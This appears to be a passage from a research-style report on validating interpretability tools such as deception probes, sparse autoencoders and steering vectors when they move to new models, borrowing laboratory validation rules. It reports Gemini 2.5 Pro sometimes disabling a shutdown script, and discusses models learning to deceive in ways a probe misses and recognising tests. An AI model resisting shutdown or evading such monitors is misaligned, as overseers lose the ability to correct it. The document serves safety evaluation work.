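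Even the better benchmarks cannot detect the small differences that researchers want to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design on Gemma, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants larger than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

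### When methods agree

Researchers without a reference often compare tools with one another. If activation patching and an analysis of the weights identify the same attention heads, the result seems more credible. But the tools may share a bias. In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a test for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, and Mechanistic Validity adapts it to circuits.

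The researcher applies at least two methods to at least two tasks, such as choosing the right name and choosing a larger number. Each method returns a set of components for each task. The similarity of two sets is their intersection over union. The results should satisfy

same task, different methods > different tasks, same method > different tasks, different methods

Suppose patching and weight analysis agree with a similarity of 0.5 on the name task, but patching's results for the two tasks have a similarity of 0.7. The choice of method then affects the answer more than the choice of task, so an agreement of 0.5 is not impressive. The tasks have to be chosen carefully, since two tasks may really share components such as induction heads.

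The researcher can run this test directly on the model of interest instead of a stand-in network, so commutability is not a problem. But the test can't detect an error that is common to every method and specific to each task. For example, two methods that use the same unrepresentative prompts could pass even though both are wrong.

In Chanin's results, the average rank correlation between SAE benchmarks was +0.44 for four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the four variants of one design. The benchmarks' rankings agreed when the differences between SAEs were large but were almost independent when they were small.

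Agreement between two benchmarks can prove little. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs by comparing how their features respond to pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. To validate the score, Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs, which they call ground truth. After they adjusted a setting to improve the match, the two benchmarks ordered 77 per cent of pairs of SAEs the same way, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

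But the SAEBench score also relies on a language model's descriptions of features. Chanin could not test that score against a known answer, and Heap and colleagues found that scores of this type often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. CE-Bench may still be a good replacement for SAEBench that takes fewer resources, but its only reference is a score that has not itself been calibrated.

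### Equally accurate instruments that disagree

Two instruments can pass the same accuracy test and still measure different things. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Indrė Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from partly overlapping sets of sensors. On later data, the models had similar average errors, their stated uncertainties were about equally reliable, and added noise degraded them similarly. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the temperature.

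Žliobaitė argues that in such a case neither model should count as a measurement of temperature, because the result depends on which acceptable model one trains. That seems too strict when the true temperature is available, because we can then check and correct each model's error at each temperature. The argument is much stronger for something like deception, where there is often no true value to check against. The temperature case is also only one example, with sensors chosen to make the point, so it shows that the result can depend on the choice of model, but not how often it does.

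Probes take little compute to train, so a developer can train several on different samples of the same labelled data, or on different datasets for the same concept, and compare their scores on new, unlabelled text. This comparison matters because probes can be unstable, as were those that Heindrich and colleagues trained to detect unanswerable questions. If the probes disagree consistently on some kind of text, such as long conversations, at least some of them are wrong there. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

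### Practical tasks and simple rivals

Even if nobody knows the true mechanism, people could come to trust an interpretability tool because it correctly predicts things that anyone can check. Thermometers were useful before anyone had a theory of heat, and *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, an online essay, attributes their value to reproducible predictions. For example, if one object reads hotter than another, it will cool when the two touch.

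For such a test to mean much, the tool has to beat a simple alternative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares classifiers trained on SAE features with logistic regression on the raw activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE classifiers did worse when training data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. One might have hoped that ready-made concepts would help in these conditions.

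Whether SAE classifiers appear better can depend on the baseline they are compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this study with a more positive one, which compared SAE classifiers with classifiers that used raw activations from only the last token. In the case study, SAE classifiers that combined information from many tokens also looked good at first, but much of their advantage disappeared once Kantamneni and colleagues let the raw-activation classifier combine tokens too.

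Results for steering are similar. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference of averages in the raw activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two were applied at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

These tests run on ordinary models, so they don't depend on the commutability of a stand-in network. But the test prompts have to resemble the prompts the tool will be used on, as Google's cyberattack probes showed. Practical success is also weak evidence about mechanism, since a classifier can use information that the model ignores.

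The comparison with simpler methods is also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because logistic regression needs someone to decide in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples. An SAE might reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to label. To test that ability, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it, some with SAEs and others with only simpler methods. The result would still depend on whether planted behaviours are as hard to find as natural ones.

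## What tests should a tool pass before use on a new model?

Laboratories seldom have perfect reference samples, but they still have to decide whether a method is ready for a new instrument or site. They follow written rules about what to test, how good the result must be and when to retest. Interpretability researchers have begun to write their own protocols, but these give more guidance on what to measure than on how good the result must be.

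### When a laboratory has to test a method again

European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods* explains that ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate non-standard methods, methods it developed itself, and standard methods it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. An unmodified standard method needs only verification. According to INAB's *Minimum verification requirements for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories*, this means showing, before introducing the method, that the laboratory can achieve the required performance. Under *A011*, the guidelines of Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, a laboratory that develops its own methods gets no accreditation until it has validated them.

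Under these rules, an interpretability tool needs validation almost every time a developer moves it to a frontier model. If researchers tested a steering recipe on Llama, a recurrent model is outside its scope, even if the developer follows the recipe exactly.

Drug companies follow Q2, a guideline from ICH, the body through which medicines regulators agree on technical requirements. The current version is *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023). Cell & Gene (2024) reports that a company moving a test to another site must now partly or fully re-validate it there. Alternatively, several sites can produce the validation data together, which is called co-validation. European Pharmaceutical Review adds that the data must meet performance criteria the company set beforehand.

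Chapter 1224 of the United States Pharmacopeia describes four routes for transferring an analytical method between laboratories: comparative testing, co-validation, re-validation and a justified waiver. In comparative testing, both laboratories analyse samples from the same batch, and their results must agree within a limit set in advance. A developer can likewise run the same prompts through an old and a new model and compare the probe scores. But this comparison is enough only for probes that measure properties of the text, such as its language, because one model may lie in response to a prompt that another answers honestly.

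The other routes have closer counterparts. Co-validation would mean building and testing a tool on several models from the start. A developer who only quantizes a model might reasonably ask for a waiver for a linear probe, because quantization did little damage in Duan's tests. The alarm threshold would still need a quick check.

ASTM E1655, an American standard for infrared calibrations, is the closest of these rules to what a probe needs. It calls for validation on samples kept out of the calibration, and for a check on whether each new spectrum resembles the calibration spectra. One such check is the leverage,

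h = x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ

where x holds the new sample's scores on the latent variables and X stacks those of the calibration samples. Suppose there is one latent variable and 50 calibration samples with scores of about 1 or −1. A typical sample has a leverage of 1/50, or 0.02. A new sample with a score of 4 has a leverage of 16/50, or 0.32, so the chemist knows that the calibration is extrapolating.

An ordinary probe gives no such warning. A developer could add one by reducing the activations to a manageable number of directions and calculating h for each new text. This check might catch a script or prompt length that was missing from the training data, but it would miss a change in how activations relate to deception if the activations themselves looked ordinary.

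### What counts as good performance?

ICH's guideline breaks performance down into separate characteristics, most of which have some counterpart in interpretability.

| Characteristic | In a drug laboratory | For an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | the test responds to the drug and not to similar substances | a deception probe stays low on fiction and on honest text about lying |
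| Accuracy | results are close to a known value | readings match labelled or planted cases |
| Precision | repeated measurements agree | results agree across random seeds, training samples and paraphrases |
| Range | results hold between stated limits | results hold for stated languages, prompt lengths and steering strengths |
| Detection limit | the smallest amount that the test can detect | the weakest form of a behaviour that the tool can detect |
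| Robustness | small changes in conditions do not matter | the chat template or the exact layer does not matter |

Precision is the easiest to measure, because a developer can retrain a probe twenty times in an afternoon and compare the results. Accuracy is the hardest, because a developer can measure it for properties that people can label and behaviours that researchers have planted, but not for the whole mechanism behind an answer.

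Interpretability papers seldom report a detection limit, although they could. ICH's formula is

detection limit = 3.3σ / S

where σ is the standard deviation of the readings on blanks and S is how much the reading rises per unit of the substance. Suppose a probe's score, averaged over an answer, has a standard deviation of 0.02 on honest answers and would rise by 0.5 if every token were deceptive. The limit is 3.3 × 0.02 / 0.5, or about 0.13, so roughly 13 per cent of the answer has to be deceptive before the probe detects it reliably. One false sentence in a long report would go unnoticed. The formula assumes that the score rises in a straight line, which a developer can check by planting deceptive passages of different lengths.

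The two fields also use "validation" differently. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that procedures such as near-infrared analysis typically need calibration, internal testing and then validation. Machine-learning researchers usually call the data for the second stage the "validation set", even though they use it to choose settings. Laboratory scientists would count only the final test on untouched data as validation.

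### Protocols from interpretability researchers

Barez and colleagues propose the broadest protocol. A researcher first specifies the model, the layers, the behaviour and the criteria for success, then chooses baselines and applies the tool with different random seeds and settings. The researcher scores the results on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people. Finally, the researcher reports all five scores, including the bad ones.

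One of the causal measures is necessity:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components) / (normal performance)

The protocol compares removing a circuit with removing random components of the same size. If removing the circuit cuts a model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.20, its necessity is 0.75, the fraction of accuracy lost. But if removing the random components cuts accuracy to 0.30, they score 0.63, and the circuit's score looks much less remarkable.

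In this protocol, specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. The score therefore depends on how many controls the researcher includes. An intervention that changes refusal by 0.6 and each control by 0.1 scores 0.67 with three controls and 0.38 with ten. A developer who uses this measure to compare two models must use the same controls on both.

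A circuit's score also depends on how researchers switch off everything outside the circuit when they test it, which is easy to overlook. They can set the outside activations to zero, to their average or to values from another prompt. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which changing this choice could reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. The paper's software library, CircuitKIT, therefore runs six diagnostics instead of reporting a single score.

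CircuitKIT also sorts its 13 circuit-finding methods by how widely its developers have tested them. Six are labeled "stable", meaning they have been tested on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The other seven have worked on GPT-2's name-completion task but have not been tried at scale or on other architectures. This is close to the laboratory distinction between verification and validation. A developer might only verify a stable method on another Llama model, but would have to validate one of the other seven. One stable method, however, handles rotary position embeddings and gated MLPs only approximately, and both are common in current models.

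*Mechanistic Tomography* focuses more on the order of tests and when to stop. It recommends starting with the measurements that take the least compute, such as gradients, and checking their predictions against real interventions of the size the developer will use. If the predictions are off by a simple factor, the developer fits that factor on some interventions and tests it on others. The developer should measure how components interact only if the remaining error is too large.

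The size of the intervention matters because large interventions expose nonlinear effects that gradients miss, while very small ones can produce changes that are hard to separate from noise. A map that predicts the effects of small interventions well may therefore fail at the strengths used for steering.

The stopping point differed between two tests on language models. On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, adding an interaction between two groups of attention heads improved the map's predictions on held-out interventions. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a corrected map without interactions already explained 98.3 per cent of the variance on held-out interventions, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it. The tasks differed as well as the models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it shows why the developer should use held-out error to decide when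 to stop adding interactions.

The paper also gives a reason to measure side effects. In a small artificial model that tracked two hidden states, researchers could push one state to its target while disturbing the other more than before. Measuring only the first state would have made this look like an improvement.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a tool should produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a translation model has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, and one neuron causes it to choose the masculine. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model is biased. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses will distinguish the two readings,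 but more sentences about male doctors will not.

This matters for transfer because a new model may separate concepts that coincided in the old one's test data. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations but that failed to generalise to web text. Under their third standard, prediction, a tool must identify inputs that will make the model fail before anyone has seen those failures. This test is demanding, and it works on a frontier model whose mechanisms nobody knows.

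These tests don't establish how good a result has to be. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating by experience, and that running all five sets of tests may take too many resources for large studies. Analytical laboratories deal with both problems by choosing tests and thresholds to suit the intended use. For example, a test for a dangerous impurity needs a lower detection limit than a test for flavour. Similarly, an interpretability tool used only to generate hypotheses doesn't need a study of its side effects.

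### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a probe misses fewer than 5 per cent of deceptive answers. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of catching all n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent when p is at the limit:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If a tool catches all of 59 positive cases, a developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If the tool misses one of the 59, the claim fails. A developer who wants to allow for one miss should plan for 93 cases at the start, because adding cases after a miss until the tool passes would invalidate the calculation.

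The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 deceptive scenarios and paraphrases each one to get ten versions. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between results for the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 300/5.5, or 55 independent cases. That is too few even for the 5 per cent claim. And no number of planted cases can bound the miss rate for deception that arises in some other way.

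False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a true case and the probe catches 95 per cent of true cases. In a million conversations, it catches 95 of the 100 true cases.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

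Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A second monitor can help. If it examined the 1,095 alarms in the second row, again caught 95 per cent of true cases and had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 90 true and ten false alarms would remain. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same activations.

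Before comparing a carried tool with a native one, a developer should decide how large a loss is acceptable, say 3 percentage points, and accept the carried tool only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. Suppose the native probe catches 95 of 100 cases and the carried probe catches 90 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval runs from about 2 points in the carried probe's favour to 12 points against it, so a loss well above 3 points remains plausible. Running both probes on the same cases usually narrows the interval.

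### A procedure for re-validation

The following steps draw on the laboratory rules, the researchers' protocols and the results of transfer experiments. They are not an established standard.

1. **State the use.** Write down what the tool is for, which inputs it will meet, and the highest acceptable rates of misses and false alarms. Do this before looking at any results from the new model.
2. **Check the installation.** Reproduce a known result on the old model with the current software. On the new model, confirm which activations the tool reads, where normalisation happens and whether one direction dominates the variance.
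3. **Run blanks and simple rivals.** Try the tool on a randomised network and compare it with random directions, keyword search or simply asking the model.
4. **Run positive controls.** Plant the behaviour at several strengths and find the weakest form that the tool detects.
5. **Choose a version.** Compare the old tool, a corrected one and a native one on the same development cases. Freeze the winner, including its layer and alarm threshold.
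6. **Test interventions.** If the tool changes the model or supports a claim about causes, use interventions of the intended strength, compare them with random ones of the same size, and measure side effects.
7. **Run the sealed test.** Use cases that nobody consulted in the earlier steps and that resemble real use. Report each language, length and type of input separately.
8. **Record the scope.** List the model version, software and inputs that the test covered, and start a control chart.

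Not every use needs every step.

| Use | Steps | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | 1–3 | the tool does better than a blank, and another method tests each hypothesis |
| Sorting transcripts for people to read | 1–5 | the tool finds known cases, and people also read a random sample of what it ranked low |
| Raising automatic alarms | 1–5, 7, 8 | the frozen tool meets its limits for misses and false alarms |
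| Steering a model in use | 1–8 | the effect is specific and the side effects are acceptable |
| Supporting a claim that a model is safe | 1–8 | outsiders hold the sealed cases, and some cases arose without anyone planting them |

A tool should pass the strictest tests when it is used to support safety claims, because these often depend on the tool finding nothing. If it finds no deception, that result alone doesn't show whether the model is safe or the tool is insensitive. When a tool suggests a false hypothesis, it wastes a researcher's time, but someone usually discovers the error.

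How much a clean result shows depends on the tool's sensitivity. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a tool gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of models without one. If the tool detects 95 per cent of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. If it detects half, the chance falls to 5.5 per cent. If it detects a tenth, the chance is still 9.5 per cent, so the clean result is almost no evidence that the model is free of hidden goals. The 10 per cent starting figure is invented. Without positive controls, a developer cannot tell which of the three results applies.

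### Changes that should trigger new tests

ICH's *Analytical procedure development*, the companion to its validation guideline, bases decisions about changes on risk, how well the procedure is understood, and performance criteria set in advance. With the same approach, a developer would not have to repeat all eight steps after every small update.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A newly pretrained model or a new architecture | every step that the use requires |
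| Further training, including chat training | labelled cases at the old threshold, and the labels of important features |
| Training that uses the tool's own score | every step, with new positive cases |
| Pruning | positive controls and the sealed test |
| Quantization, or merging an adapter | a short check of the alarm threshold |
| New languages, images or much longer prompts | the sealed test, on the new inputs |
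| A new system prompt, chat template or software | the installation check and the control chart |
| A more serious use | the steps that the new use adds |
| A control-chart result outside the action limits | no reliance on the tool until someone finds the cause |

Training a model to lower a probe's deception score needs particular care, because the model may stop deceiving or may learn to deceive in ways the probe does not detect. Retesting on the old positive cases can't show which happened if the model has learned to behave well on them.

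A change in how a tool is used is easy to miss because the tool itself doesn't change. For example, a researcher might find a feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested, a colleague might use it to sort transcripts, and a year later a safety report might cite its low average activation. The tool would then have moved from the first row of the earlier table to the last without anyone running the tests in between.

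### Outside scrutiny of a safety claim

The demands on a tool should be highest when it supports claims like the one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models is low. One step in the argument is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. This rests partly on an alignment assessment of the current models and partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier ones. The appeal to experience is a transfer argument, since it applies what the company learned from old models to new ones. The report lists among its limitations that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

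Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

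In laboratory terms, the reviewers accepted the result but doubted the test's sensitivity. They accepted it because of the model's limited capability, which stops being reassuring once the next model is more capable. The review covers the whole safety argument, not interpretability tools in particular, but the same doubt about sensitivity would apply to a probe or steering vector cited in such an argument.

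Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. An outsider who only reads a company's account can find gaps in the reasoning but can't run a sealed test.

METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The threshold and the overall risk judgement are different tests, so a model can cross the threshold without changing the judgement.

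Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing such claims is premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the model to pass them. This is a fair description of safety claims as a whole, but it applies less to a narrow claim about one tool, such as a miss rate below 5 per cent on a stated kind of input. An outsider could check that claim today if the company ran the sealed cases.

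### Is formal testing worth the trouble?

A native probe, trained on the new model, still needs testing even though it is often easy to build. Building one avoids transferring the old probe's weights, and for refusal it took only a few dozen labelled requests. But the method still comes from another model, as do the assumptions about which layer and token to read. Native calibrations have also failed in chemistry, where the wheat calibration looked accurate in cross-validation but did badly on the test set. Step 5 therefore treats the native tool as one of several candidates, and whichever is selected goes through the same sealed test.

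In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should judge methods by whether they help with a concrete task. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and tracked progress mainly by reconstruction error, without knowing how small the error needed to be. It learned more by testing a specific prediction, that SAE-based classifiers would cope better with unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not. The team also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

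Much of this agrees with the laboratory approach, because a task with a measurable result tests a tool for a stated use. The two approaches differ on how far success on that task can justify other uses. The team itself warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The team's main example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested, shows when light testing is enough. People could see the misbehaviour in the transcripts, so the finding did not depend on fully validating the steering vector. If no misbehaviour had appeared, the result would have meant little without evidence that the vector removed the awareness.

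Other critics think practical tests already have too much influence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability tools compete with methods that never look inside the model and have less overhead, so the tools that survive are the ones that score well enough on some metric, not necessarily the ones that produce understanding. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader similarly doubts that anyone could have justified the most important scientific breakthroughs in advance by their likely uses. These are good reasons not to impose the full procedure on exploratory work, but they don't justify exempting a tool that a company relies on to block attacks or to argue that a model is safe.

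The hardest problem is finishing the tests in time. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a risk assessment that covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, and their review appeared on 20 October, 97 days later. A company may update a model several times in that period, so a three-month protocol will often finish after the model it tested has gone out of use.

Developers can write the test cases, set the error limits and prepare the blanks before a model exists, then practise on intermediate versions during training. Labels for the model's own conduct, such as whether it lied, require the finished model and will probably take longest to produce. Sealed cases also become less useful with repeated use, because each round of results gives developers hints about what the cases contain. An outside body could reduce this problem by keeping a large pool of cases and drawing a fresh sample each time.

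If the developer still cannot finish the tests before release, it can limit the tool to uses supported by the tests the tool has already passed. For example, the developer can use an SAE that has passed only the first three steps to generate hypotheses for other methods to test, and use other evidence to justify releasing the model.
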